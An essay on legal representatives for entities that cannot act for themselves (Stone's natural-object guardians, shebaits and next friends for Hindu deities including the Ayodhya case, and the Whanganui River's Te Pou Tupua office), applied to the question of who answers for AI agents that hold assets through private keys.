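# Who speaks for an entity that cannot represent itself, and what that means for AI agents holding assets

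## What it means to act for an entity that cannot act for itself

In law, a representative is someone who makes decisions, holds property or goes to court for an entity that cannot do so itself. Guardians do this for children, directors for companies, and temple managers for Hindu deities. Under New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the Whanganui River owns parts of its own bed, and a two-person office signs documents for it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions such as paying, trading or agreeing terms. Its position is nearly the reverse of the river's. It can send money abroad in seconds, but nobody can sue it because existing law does not treat it as able to owe anything.

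Guardians, trustees and managers have long acted for those who, like the river, cannot act for themselves. It is less clear how far they help with the AI agent's difficulty, and the answer depends on some legal ideas that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

### Having rights, using them and answering for harm

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings and companies both qualify. When a bakery company leases a shop, the company is the tenant, so the lease survives the death of the company's founder. A legal person does not need a mind or a body. Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, counted cities, nation-states and ships among the law's inanimate right-holders, and recalled how odd the business corporation had once seemed to judges. Different kinds of legal person also have different rights.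 An American corporation can own land and sue, but it cannot plead the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

Capacity is the power to exercise one's rights oneself. A newborn who inherits a house owns it immediately, but she cannot sell it or sue a tenant for the rent, so an adult has to do these things for her. Adults can lose capacity. The California statute that Stone quoted in 1972 covered anyone who, because of old age, illness or another cause, could not manage property unaided and was therefore vulnerable to "artful or designing persons".

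An entity is answerable for harm if a court can order it to compensate the people it injures, and in practice it must also have assets to collect. This is separate from having rights and from being able to use them. A river can hold title to land without having a way to sign documents, and an AI agent can use a payment card without owing debts of its own. People perhaps expect the three to come together because a company has rights, uses them through its directors and staff, and pays its debts from its own funds.

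### Acting for another, and paying for another

The most familiar kind of representative is the legal agent, a person with authority to act for another. The agent's acts bind that other person, who is called the principal. In Stone's example, a paper mill's purchasing agent orders 1,000 drums of acid, and the supplier can make the mill pay even though the mill's owners never spoke to the supplier. A principal chooses the agent and can dismiss them. A child or a river cannot choose a guardian, so the guardian's authority comes from elsewhere, usually a court or a statute.

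Calling software an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in law. Someone who uses an AI agent to shop may well have to pay for what it buys, but a court would normally reach that result by treating the software as that person's tool rather than as their legal agent.

Many representatives owe a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act for another's benefit and avoid or disclose conflicts with their own interests. A guardian who sells a child's house to his own brother at a discount breaches this duty even if the child never finds out. The duty is strict because the person it protects often cannot check what the representative is doing.

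Vicarious liability means answering for another's wrongs. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on her round, her employer has to compensate the cyclist, even if the employer trained her well and did nothing wrong. In English law, a firm that deploys an AI agent does not appear to be liable for it in this way. Lavy, Munden and colleagues (2026) set out the present law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports. Their reasoning, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explained in *AI and liability* (2026), is that a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable. An AI tool is not a legal person and commits no wrong of its own, so there is no liability for the firm to take over. An employer may still be liable for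 an employee who misuses AI. Some duties also stay with whoever owes them, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital that used AI would probably be liable for the resulting harm even if it had not been negligent in using it.

The statement does not bind courts, though judges are likely to consult it. According to the statement, most other claims depend on negligence, where the victim must show that some person or firm was careless. In *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the law firm Slaughter and May writes that a dispute over a chatbot's false statements, for instance, would focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the output itself. If nobody was at fault and no contract covers the loss, the person who suffered it usually bears it. Strict liability (liability without fault) applies to defective products, but it probably matters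 only where the AI is part of a physical product.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot was tested thoroughly and designed to avoid hurting people, and no one can find out why the injury happened. Saying they did not foresee it would be a weak defence for the makers, because negligence law requires only that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a robot moving around a baby plainly might hurt it. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they may have broken no duty, and then the family has no one to claim from. The Commission adds that plenty of harm unrelated to AI also goes uncompensated, so such a gap is not automatically a defect in the law.

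Which creditors can collect from which property also depends on asset partitioning, the practice of keeping a pool of property legally separate so that only some creditors can reach it. If a plumber trades through a company, a customer with a judgment against the company can have the company's van seized but ordinarily not the plumber's home. The plumber's personal creditors can go after her shares in the company, but they cannot simply take the van. Companies and trusts create this kind of separation, but calling an account "the AI agent's money" does not.

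### What a private key does

An AI agent holds digital assets through a wallet, which stores a private key. The assets themselves are entries in a ledger that many computers keep in sync, and the key is a secret number that lets whoever holds it move them. To make a payment, the wallet software writes an instruction giving the amount and destination, and uses the key to compute a digital signature for it. The other computers test the signature against a matching public number. If it fits and the balance is large enough, they record the transfer. No one checks who produced the signature or whether they had any right to the money.

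So controlling a key is different from legally owning the coins. Suppose a charity's treasurer keeps the key to the charity's wallet on her laptop. She can empty the wallet, but the coins belong to the charity, and a court can order her to return them. If the laptop burns and there is no copy of the key, the charity still owns the coins but can never move them.

An AI agent with a key has the treasurer's power over the assets. It cannot own them because it is not a legal person, so they belong to some human or firm, and it may take a lawsuit to establish which. Enforcing the judgment is harder, because most treasurers would obey a court rather than risk a fine or prison, but software faces neither. If no human holds a copy of the key, a claimant could win the case and still have no way to get the money.

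### Stone's guardian for natural objects

The modern idea of giving a non-human entity its own representative in court owes a great deal to Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. He began by imagining a polluter who does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, while the downstream landowners who sue can prove only $3,000 in losses of their own. If stopping would cost more than $3,000, the polluter pays the landowners and keeps polluting, and none of the money goes to restocking the fish. Even landowners who win an injunction (a court order to stop) can accept money not to enforce it.

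Stone therefore proposed three tests for whether a thing holds legal rights. Legal action must be possible at its own behest, the court must take injury to it into account, and the remedy must benefit it. He illustrated them with two imaginary slave societies. In one, if someone beats a slave, the master can sue to recover the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue and recover for his own pain. Both arrangements discourage beating slaves, but the slave has a right only in the second. The stream was in the same position as the slave in the first society.

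He based his remedy on how courts already dealt with people who had become senile and companies that had gone bankrupt. A friend of a natural object who thinks it is in danger (he had in mind groups such as the Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation) applies to a court to become its guardian. The guardian can inspect the land, monitor pollution and speak for it at official hearings. If the law offers redress, the guardian sues in the land's name, without having to prove that the damage hurt any of the group's members. Where possible, the court measures the harm by the cost of repair, such as dredging and restocking. The money goes into a trust fund that the guardian administers for the object's benefit, and the fund also pays the guardian's fees. If the guardian loses, the judgment binds the natural object, so the same campaigners cannot regroup under a new name and sue again.

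Stone expected the objection that nobody can know what a river needs. He replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more confidence than the Attorney General could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a case. But the lawn is an easy example because its owner has already decided that it should be green. It is harder to judge whether a river needs a dam removed when a wetland has grown up around the reservoir, and Stone conceded in a footnote that such judgments get less certain as the entity gets larger. He was more persuasive on the objection that government departments already did the job. He answered that departments have several goals and many interest groups to satisfy, and that a person most wants independent counsel when the government is acting on his behalf.

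In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the United States Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club could not sue to stop a development in California's Mineral King Valley because it lacked standing, the right to bring a case. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue. Stone's article was about natural objects, but it briefly mentioned computers as another candidate for the same analysis. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum later asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

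### Four questions about any representative

Stone's scheme shows that an arrangement of this kind has to settle who appoints the representative and whose interests the representative must serve. For Stone, a court appoints the representative when a friend of the natural object applies. The representative must serve the natural object's own interests, even where the neighbours would rather keep the jobs at the mill.

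Stone was less sure who could challenge the representative. Courts could already remove a guardian for a conflict of interest, but somebody has to notice the conflict and complain, and a forest has no relatives with money at stake. He suggested borrowing from charity law, under which the state's Attorney General commonly supervises charities.

Stone thought the river's trust fund might pay judgments against the river as well as receive compensation awarded to it, since rivers drown people and flood crops.

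The same questions have no settled answers for an AI agent. Often the person who set it up has not appointed a representative, so whoever holds the password or key fills the role by default.

### Protecting the entity, or protecting others from it

A representative can protect the entity, as a guardian protects a child, or protect outsiders from it, by giving them someone to complain to and something to collect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes obligations to an entity, with the Whanganui River as its example, from obligations of an entity, with ships as its example. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if the owner does not come forward, sell it to pay the claim. Even an innocent owner may lose the ship. Stone cited an 1844 American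 case in which the government condemned and sold a ship that had been used for piracy without its owners' knowledge or consent.

Protecting an entity and protecting other people from it can require opposite rules. The people who profit from using a river should not control the choice of its guardian. When the aim is to protect strangers from an AI agent, who chooses the representative matters less than whether that representative is identifiable, within reach of a court and able to pay. Personal immunity makes sense for a river's guardian, since few people would take the role if they could lose their house over it, and the New Zealand Parliament protected the Whanganui's office-holders from personal liability for what they do in good faith within their role. But if the only person who answers for an AI agent has the same immunity, its victims may have nobody to claim from. A river's fund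 should be hard for outsiders to drain, while a fund that stands behind an AI agent is useful only if outsiders can claim from it. Stone's river both collects damages and pays for floods, so any money it pays to a flooded farmer is no longer available to protect the river.

For AI agents that hold assets today, protecting outsiders is the more pressing purpose. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, holds that AI has no interests of its own for the law to protect. Leibo and colleagues are more open to the idea that it might, and imagine a family that comes to feel duties towards an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, but a program that trades tokens is a very different case. Neither paper treats full personhood as the only way to hold someone to account. Baeyaert points out that the law can assign liability for AI without making it a legal person, and warns that personhood might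 let developers shift the blame onto the AI. This risk matters because a court that arrests a ship holds something valuable, whereas anyone can copy software in minutes and the copy a court seizes may be worth nothing. A person with a claim would therefore depend on money that somebody had set aside in advance, or on a sponsor, meaning an identifiable human or firm that is legally responsible for the AI agent.

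## Hindu deities: the temple manager, the next friend and the Ayodhya case

Hindu deities have had human representatives in Indian courts for well over a century. Their temples own farmland, houses, jewels and bank accounts. Families, priests, worshippers and governments have gone to court over who controls this property, so judges have developed fairly detailed rules on who may speak for a deity, including when two people both claim that role.

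### How an idol comes to own land

Suppose a merchant sets aside the rents of a village to pay for the worship of an image of Krishna, and later dies. He gave up the land, and the managers who collect the rents never bought or inherited it. An English donor would probably have created a trust, but Hindu donors did not need one and often left only a grant or a will. When managers sold a field or kept the offerings, judges in British India had to decide who owned the property. From the late nineteenth century, they held that the idol did.

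An early case, reported in 1888, concerned a temple at Dakor in western India whose income had grown well beyond the cost of worship. The men who received the offerings told the Bombay High Court that the offerings belonged to them. Justice West remarked that they presented the idol as a god when they invited gifts, and as "a mere block of stone" when they wanted to keep the gifts. He reasoned that if the idol was a legal person, it could own cash and jewels as well as land, and anyone who held this property for it had to use it for the temple's purposes.

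In *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors*, the 2019 judgment in the Ayodhya dispute, the Supreme Court of India reviewed these older cases and concluded that the legal person is the donor's religious purpose and the idol is its visible form. This explains the outcome of a case from Bengal. A Maharaja's family had given land for the worship of a Shiva idol, a river washed the idol away, and the men who held the land refused to worship at its replacement. The Calcutta High Court held that the gift had survived the loss of the idol, so the men still had to spend the land's income on worship.

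God is not a legal person in Indian law. The English Court of Appeal gave a practical reason in 1991, when a temple in Tamil Nadu was trying to recover a statue that a dealer had sold in London. If the Supreme Being owned all temple property, the same person would be on both sides of any lawsuit between two temples.

Lawyers say that an idol owns property only "in an ideal sense", because the idol cannot use or enjoy it. In a 1956 case, the Supreme Court treated the worshippers as the true beneficiaries, since the donor's aim is to give people somewhere to pray. Even so, the court held in 1969 that the government could tax an idol through its manager.

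### What a shebait may do

The manager of a deity's property and worship is called a shebait. The founder usually names one in the deed of gift. If not, the office normally passes to the founder's heirs. A shebait looks after the land, pays for the daily offerings, hires priests and sues on the deity's behalf. A priest who only conducts the worship is the shebait's employee, and he does not become shebait no matter how many generations of his family have done the job.

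In 1875 the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British India, compared the shebait to the manager of a child's estate. An idol, like a newborn heir, owns property it cannot look after, so somebody needs enough power to preserve it. People therefore often call a deity a "perpetual minor", as the Indian History Collective's *Temples Deities and the Law* does. The comparison also limits the shebait to using his powers for the worship and the property, so he may part with land when the deity's needs require it, but he may not sell it for his own profit. A court can order the buyer to return land that a shebait sold improperly.

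The comparison with a child has limits. A deity never grows up, so it can never call its guardian to account. Indian law also extends the deadline for a lawsuit when the person entitled to sue is a child, and if that applied to a perpetual minor, its claims would never expire. In a case from the early 1900s, a shebait was allowed to sue late for land taken from an idol, but only because he had been under age himself at the time. The Privy Council held that the right to sue was his, not the idol's. In the Ayodhya case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that perpetual minority exempts a deity from deadlines.

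A trustee must generally avoid profiting from the role, but a shebait usually takes a share of the income from the deity's land, and his office can pass to his heirs like property. This gives him a reason to look after the land, but spending more on the worship may leave less for him.

If a deity has no lawful shebait, courts will accept as shebait someone who has long had complete and exclusive charge of the deity's affairs, even if nobody appointed them. Such a shebait may recover property only for the deity's benefit, whereas an AI agent's private key places no such condition on whoever holds it.

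People outside a public temple's management can also go to court. The state's Advocate-General, or two or more people with an interest in the temple who have the court's permission, can ask it to order accounts, remove whoever is in charge or draw up a new scheme of management.

### The Mullick family quarrel

In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (Shaw, 1925), the Privy Council decided a dispute among the shebaits of a family idol. Mutty Lal Mullick had installed the idol in his Calcutta house before he died in 1846. His adopted son Jadulal later built a separate hall for it, and in 1888 he signed a deed requiring the idol to stay there unless the family provided another building of at least equal value. After Jadulal's death, his three sons took turns conducting the worship for a year each. One of them, Pramatha, had moved elsewhere, and he took the idol home for his years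 in 1911 and 1914. When his turn came again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna, who had recently come of age, objected that the deed forbade moving the idol.

Counsel on Pradyumna's side had argued in Calcutta that the idol was simply family property, and when the judges pressed him, he agreed that Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council rejected this. It read the deed as giving the idol a building, which left the idol free to live elsewhere. In Shaw's words, "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and the shebait expresses that will, provided he conducts the worship properly and respects the family members who take part.

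Taken literally, this lets a shebait move the idol to suit himself and report that the idol wished to go. It also doesn't resolve a case in which three shebaits report three different wishes. Shaw recognised at least the second problem. Each brother had argued for his own rights, and nobody had appeared for the idol, although the result might affect it badly. The women of the family, who had a right to join in the worship but no part in managing it, were not parties either. The Privy Council therefore set aside both lower decisions and sent the case back for the High Court to appoint a disinterested next friend, someone with no stake in the quarrel who would conduct the case on the idol's behalf. The High Court was also to add the women as parties and settle a scheme of worship.

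In 2019 the Supreme Court of India wrote that an object "cannot express any will" even after the law has made it a person, and that it represents the interests of human beings. This seems a better account than one that gives the deity a will of its own, because a court can ask whether moving an idol would make it harder for the family to worship, but it cannot check a shebait's report of what the idol wants.

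### Who could sue for Ram at Ayodhya

The Ayodhya dispute concerned 1,500 square yards of land in northern India where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood on the land. On the night of 22 December 1949, fifty or sixty people broke in and put idols of Ram under the central dome. A magistrate then took control of the inner courtyard. The mosque was demolished on 6 December 1992.

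A worshipper sued for access to the idols in 1950. The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, sued in 1959 to manage the site, saying it was the deity's shebait. The Sunni Central Waqf Board, a Muslim body, claimed the site as a mosque in 1961. Nobody sued in the name of the deity, known as Ram Lalla or the infant Ram, until 1989, when a devotee, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, brought a case as next friend. He listed the idol as the first plaintiff, the birthplace as the second and himself as the third.

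A civil judge appointed Agarwal as next friend on 1 July 1989. After Agarwal died in 2002, the Allahabad High Court appointed T. P. Verma, and in 2010 Triloki Nath Pande took over because Verma was ill. The Supreme Court allowed the change on condition that Verma undertook to be responsible for the costs already incurred. A next friend can therefore be personally liable for costs, although any land he wins goes to the deity.

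The Akhara objected that only a shebait can sue for a deity. It had claimed to be the shebait for thirty years, and Agarwal had not accused it of any mismanagement. Rajeev Dhavan, counsel for the Waqf Board, agreed with the objection, which helped his case because he was also arguing that the Akhara had filed its own suit too late. If he was right about both, the only party entitled to sue for the deity had missed its deadline, and the deity's claim would fail without the court considering who owned the land.

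At the hearing, the judges asked the Akhara's counsel whether the Akhara was acting against the deity by trying to stop the deity's lawsuit. He offered to drop the objection if the deity's side accepted the Akhara as shebait. The judges called this untenable, because a person's right to sue for a deity cannot depend on a bargain between the parties.

Earlier judges had disagreed about what worshippers can do when a shebait acts against the deity's interests, for example by selling temple land to a friend. Justice Pal of the Calcutta High Court thought that worshippers should sue only in their own names, because if a next friend sues as the deity and loses, the deity loses too. He worried about meddlers whose fitness no court had examined. But a worshipper who sues in his own name can usually get only a declaration that the sale does not bind the deity, which leaves the buyer on the land.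 In a 1967 case the Supreme Court therefore let a worshipper sue as the deity to recover property, since a shebait who has sold land improperly is unlikely to sue to get it back.

The Supreme Court of India drew these cases together in three rules:

- A lawfully appointed shebait has the exclusive right to sue for the deity.
- If the shebait is negligent or hostile to the deity's interests, any person with an interest in the endowment may sue on the deity's behalf.
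- If another party contests the next friend's good faith or interest in the endowment, the court must decide the point.

Dhavan had urged the judges to go further and admit only court-appointed next friends. The judges thought this too burdensome, partly because worshippers are often the first to notice that a shebait is misbehaving.

The first rule assumes a deed that names the shebait. Ayodhya had no such deed, so the Akhara had to prove that it had become shebait in practice, through long and exclusive management. The court found that the Akhara had shown only scattered acts of management, rejected its claim and let the next friend's suit go ahead.

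The check on next friends is probably the weakest part of this scheme. Mohd. Hashim challenged Agarwal's appointment in 1989, partly because nobody had stated that Agarwal's interests did not conflict with the deity's. The Supreme Court treated this as an allegation without evidence, and added that courts had approved the next friends by their own orders anyway. A judge may look into a next friend's fitness without being asked, but in practice much depends on someone objecting with evidence. At Ayodhya, the people with the most reason to object were the deity's opponents.

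### Why the court refused to make the land a person

Even Dhavan accepted that the idol was a legal person, but the parties disputed whether the second plaintiff, the birthplace, was one too. The deity's lawyers said that pilgrims worshipped the land itself, so the land was a deity and therefore a legal person. C. S. Vaidyanathan, one of them, added that nobody can possess a legal person or divide it into shares. On his argument, even a mosque that had stood on the site for centuries gave Muslims no claim to the land.

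The judges refused mainly because of that consequence. If an idol owns a field, a neighbour can still claim it, and someone who has occupied it openly for long enough may acquire it. If the field is itself a person, there is no property left to claim. The neighbour would lose his rights because of what other people believed about the land, and no court could test that belief. The judges thought this incompatible with a secular constitution, which requires courts to decide who owns land without asking whose faith is stronger.

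It was also hard to establish the boundaries of the land claimed for the deity. A deed of gift normally describes the land it covers, but no one had produced a deed giving this site to the deity. One High Court judge had wondered whether a birthplace is a room, a house or a whole city. The deity's lawyers answered that pilgrims marked the boundary when they walked around the site in prayer. The Supreme Court replied that people make this walk to worship and do not mean to fix a property line.

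The judges also saw no gap in the law that required a new legal person. Earlier courts had recognised idols as owners because donated land would otherwise have had no clear owner. Ordinary property law could already settle who owned the Ayodhya site, and courts had other ways to protect worshippers' access. Under the ruling, a natural object such as a rock or ice formation might still qualify as a legal person if worshippers recognise the form of a god in it.

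Without that shortcut, the court decided ownership on evidence of who had used and possessed the site, and it awarded all of it to the deity's side. The judges told the central government to set up a trust to hold the land, with a role for the Akhara. They also ordered that the Waqf Board receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque.

### Receivers in the temples of Mathura

When people dispute who should manage a temple, a court can appoint a receiver to run it until the case ends. Agarwal (2024), an Allahabad High Court judge unrelated to the Ayodhya next friend's case, wrote that this had become "the new norm" in Mathura. The district judge had sent him a list of 197 temples, with lawsuits dating from 1923 to 2024. In the famous temples of Vrindavan, Govardhan and Barsana, the receivers were practising advocates from the Mathura court. A receiver controls the temple only while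 the case is open, and Agarwal concluded that the receivers had an interest in keeping it open.

A receiver who does nothing keeps his position, so the problem can arise even when no advocate is dishonest. According to Verdictum's *Advocates & District Administration Should Be Kept Away From Management*, the High Court also found that practising lawyers could not give a temple enough time and that the appointments had become a status symbol. It asked the district judge to finish the cases as quickly as possible.

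In May 2025 the Supreme Court of India (2025) set out these findings in its own judgment on the receivers. Verdictum's *Persons From Vaishnav Sampradayas Must Be Appointed As Receivers Of Mathura Temples* reported that the court's remedy was to choose receivers from the Vaishnav sects, the Hindu traditions to which these temples belong. Such receivers may well care more about the worship, but they too lose their posts when the cases end. Agarwal's request to finish the cases therefore deals more directly with the conflict of interest.

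The May judgment also affected the Banke Bihari temple in Vrindavan, where two groups of hereditary temple servants had long been at odds. The Wire reported that in 2023 the High Court approved a state government plan for a corridor at the temple but refused to let the government pay for it from the deity's bank account. In May 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the money to buy five acres of land. The government also issued an ordinance creating a trust to run the temple. According to SCC Online's *SC constitutes Committee led by former Allahabad HC Judge to supervise functioning*, the ordinance overturned a 1939 management scheme.

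On 8 August 2025 a different bench of the Supreme Court appointed a committee headed by Ashok Kumar, a retired High Court judge, to supervise the temple's day-to-day running. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court forms panel headed by ex-Allahabad HC judge to oversee functioning* listed drinking water, washrooms and crowd corridors among the committee's tasks. The Supreme Court left the High Court to decide whether the ordinance was valid. Until then, it suspended only the provisions that let the government set up its trust, according to the Deccan Herald's *SC appoints retired judge led committee to oversee functioning of Shri Banke* (2025). LiveLaw's *Banke Bihari Temple* reported that the judges said at the hearing they would recall the May directions in favour of the government and give the Goswamis, the temple's traditional caretakers, seats on the committee.

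The temple's own fund pays the chairman 200,000 rupees a month, according to IANS's *SC forms high-power committee to manage affairs of Shri Bankey Bihari Ji*. The committee was to serve until the High Court ruled, so its paid members also stood to gain from delay. But a retired judge who is not arguing the case has less power to delay it than an advocate practising in the local court.

### Does personhood empower the deity or its community?

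Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that making an idol a legal person gives rights to the community behind it. The effect depends on who the opponent is. When devotees quarrel over a temple's income, as at Banke Bihari, the property stays within the community whoever wins. At Ayodhya the opponent was another community, and Singh describes property rights in that setting as a positional good, meaning something that people value partly because others do not have it.

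Parts of the case law support Singh. The Ayodhya judges wrote that the benefits of an artificial legal person ultimately go to human beings. In 1904 a Madras judge suggested that the law could treat the community of worshippers, instead of the idol, as the legal person, and thought this would make no practical difference. Personhood also gave the Hindu side a second chance at Ayodhya. The Supreme Court held that the Akhara's 1959 suit was too late but that the deity's 1989 suit was in time.

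The best reply is that devotees cannot do as they like with a deity's property. Oza (2026), in *Personification in Private Law*, argues that treating an idol or a river as a person creates a new place where decisions are made, separate from the people around it. If a club had owned the Dakor temple's treasure, its members could perhaps have voted to divide it among themselves, but the men who received the offerings could not, because they held them for the idol. A single worshipper can sue a shebait who sells the deity's land, even if most of the congregation approves.

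A deity's rights are also much narrower than a citizen's. In 2018 a lawyer told the Supreme Court that it was ignoring the constitutional rights of the deity at Sabarimala, a temple that excluded women of menstruating age. *Deities' Rights* reports that only one judge addressed the claim, and he said that a deity does not have constitutional rights just because it has some legal rights.

Oza's point is convincing for disputes among devotees, where the representative's duties protect one worshipper against another. It helps less at Ayodhya, because the next friend owed his duties to the deity and none of them required him to consider what Muslims would lose. Muslims had to rely on ordinary property law, which at least let them contest the deity's title. They could not have done even this if the court had made the land itself a legal person.

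## Rivers: the Whanganui office and the stayed Ganges order

The Ayodhya judges refused to make a piece of land a legal person, partly because other people would then have lost their claims to it. Two years earlier, on 20 March 2017, New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act, which made the Whanganui River a legal person, received royal assent. On the same day, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The New Zealand Act sets out in detail who speaks for the river, what it owns and which debts it can owe. The Indian judges named three officials to look after their rivers but left most of these matters open. The Supreme Court of India suspended the High Court's order that July.

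### What the Whanganui River owns

The Act settles a dispute between the Whanganui iwi (a Māori tribe) and the Crown (the New Zealand state) over the Crown's past treatment of the river and the people who live by it. They signed a deed of settlement in August 2014. According to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, the settlement included $80 million in redress, $1 million to set up the legal framework and $30 million for a fund to restore the river. *The River as a Separate Legal Person* (Martin, 2023) stresses that this was mainly a political settlement and was not designed as a scheme of environmental management. Its political origin probably explains several of the Act's gaps.

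The New Zealand Parliament gave the name Te Awa Tupua to the whole Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and its "physical and metaphysical elements". Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person. Parliament then transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to it. Private owners kept theirs, so the river owns only some stretches of its bed. It cannot sell or mortgage the land it received, but it can grant leases of less than 35 years.

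Ownership does not always bring control. Stretches of the bed in a national park or reserve kept that status after the transfer, and the conservation authorities kept their powers over them. The river's representative acts as landowner only on the remaining stretches. Later legislation still has to take account of the river's title. For example, the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which deals with land claims in the same region, has a clause on land whose legal description may include part of the riverbed.

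### Two people in one office

The river acts through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which two people hold together. Under section 20, the iwi with interests in the river nominate one holder, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other for the Crown after consulting other ministers. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comments. The two sides then jointly appoint both people for three years. The Whanganui Chronicle described the office as a single role that represents neither the Crown nor the iwi.

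Section 19 lists the office's duties: to speak for the river, protect its health and well-being, act as landowner, run the fund and report to the iwi. In carrying them out, the office must act in the river's interests and follow four values written into the Act, one of which is that the iwi have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health. These values provide more guidance than a shebait's bare duty to serve a deity, but they will not settle every case. Because the Act defines "health and well-being" to include economic health, a fish farm that slightly dirties the water but employs forty local people could be good or bad for the river, and the office's two members have to judge which. Neither has a casting vote, so they presumably have to agree before they act.

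The nominators can remove a member only if they agree, so a minister annoyed that the office opposed a government dam cannot dismiss anyone alone. The same rule protects a lazy member as long as one nominator is content. Local residents have no part in removal, whereas Indian law lets any worshipper with an interest in a temple sue for the deity when the shebait neglects it. A resident could presumably ask a court to review a particular decision, as with other public bodies.

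The nominators and Parliament at least see the accounts. The office must publish an annual report, which a minister presents to the House of Representatives, and either nominator can then ask for more information. The Auditor-General audits the office. A separate auditor examines the river's accounts, including the fund, but the office chooses that auditor, so oversight is weaker for the larger sum.

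For tax purposes, the office and the river count as one person, so nobody has to work out which of them earned or spent a given sum. The office's income is normally exempt, but if the office spends money for a purpose outside the Act's framework, the law treats the amount spent as taxable income. For example, an office that put $50,000 into an unrelated property venture would have $50,000 of taxable income that year. The tax authority can collect the tax from either the office or the river.

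### Good-faith immunity and the river's debts

Section 14 gives the river the rights and liabilities of a person, and section 21 makes the office responsible for those liabilities. The office's two members do not have to pay personally if they acted in good faith and their actions related to their role under the Act. Other representatives have less protection. A next friend at Ayodhya had to accept responsibility for costs before he could step down, and trustees can be personally liable for debts they take on as trustees.

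Members who act in good faith are immune from liability even if they are careless. Suppose they honestly but carelessly let someone build an unsafe jetty on the riverbed, and it collapses and injures a child. The child might have a claim against the river but would have none against the members. The river would bear the cost of their mistake and probably could not recover it from them. The immunity would not apply to a member who had taken a bribe to approve the jetty.

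Section 56 frees the river from liability, on the land it received from the Crown, for contamination that dates from the Crown's ownership, for structures and authorised activities that were already there, and for public access and navigation. The Crown keeps any liability it already had for the contamination, structures and activities.

It is less clear what someone with any other kind of claim could collect. The Act forbids the sale of most of the river's land, so a creditor probably could not force a sale. The $30 million fund, Te Korotete, belongs to the river, but the office must distribute the Crown's contribution as competitive grants. Only the income from that contribution, and any money from other sources, can pay for the office's own costs. If the office cannot meet a liability connected with the land it received from the Crown, it must notify two ministers and the trustees of Ngā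 Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the iwi's trust, but they do not have to help. Even a fairly modest judgment against the river could therefore go unpaid.

### A check on the office's own consent

The most original part of the design is section 63, which deals with a representative who gives approval too easily. Under the Resource Management Act 1991, New Zealand's main planning statute, a company that wants to dig in a riverbed or discharge waste into the water applies to the local council for a resource consent. The council decides whom the project would affect, and must normally ignore the effects on any of those people who approve it in writing. This makes sense for neighbours, because a man who does not mind noise from the workshop next door does not need the council to protect him from it.

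Under section 63, the council must not disregard any effect on the Whanganui, even if it has treated the river's office as an affected person and the office has consented in writing. Without this rule, the written consent of the two people who hold the office would stop the council from considering harm to the river. Suppose a gravel company offers to pay for a wetland upstream, and the office approves its plan to dredge. The council still has to consider what dredging would do to the fish and the banks.

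Outsiders can usually rely on a representative's consent unless somebody later proves it was improper, as a worshipper must to challenge a shebait's sale of temple land. Section 63 brings in a second decision-maker before any harm occurs, without anyone having to accuse the office of misconduct.

The check weakens the office's bargaining position, because its approval is less useful to the gravel company if the council may still refuse. That gives the office less to offer when it asks for the wetland. The check is also fairly mild, because the council only has to consider the effects and can still grant the consent. Section 63 works by overriding two named provisions of the Resource Management Act, so if Parliament replaced that statute, it would have to write the protection again.

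### No rights in water

The river does not own its water. Under section 16, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise, it does not create or affect rights in water, fish or plants, limit existing private property rights in the river, or change how other statutes apply. Nobody needs the office's consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge into it (section 46). A farmer who wants to pump from the river applies to the council, which may decide that the office is an affected person. If he also wants to attach a pump to a part of the bed that the river owns, he may need the office's permission as landowner.

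Existing consents continue too. The largest example is the Tongariro hydropower scheme, which diverts water from the Whanganui's headwaters. The NZ Herald reported that the iwi were not consulted before the scheme went ahead, and that people have long seen it as an affront to the river's spiritual integrity. The Act left the diversion in place and gave Genesis Energy, which runs the scheme, one of up to 17 seats on the group that writes a strategy for the river.

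The office can influence decisions about water. Councils must tell it about any application to dam the river or discharge into it that is likely to go out for public comment, and must consult it on who will sit on the hearing panel. A council that draws up a regional plan must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values. For a single application, such as one for a new discharge pipe, the council need only have "particular regard" to them. In both cases the council must explain in its written decision how it met this duty.

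Martin argues that these provisions leave the office with little means of carrying out the Act's principles. Its influence over the water is limited, and the Act doesn't explain what would count as failing to give "particular regard", so the members have little guidance on when to step in. He worries that the river's legal status could become "more appearance than reality". His point about water is sound, because a representative concerned mainly with a river's flow has no veto over anyone who takes water out of it.

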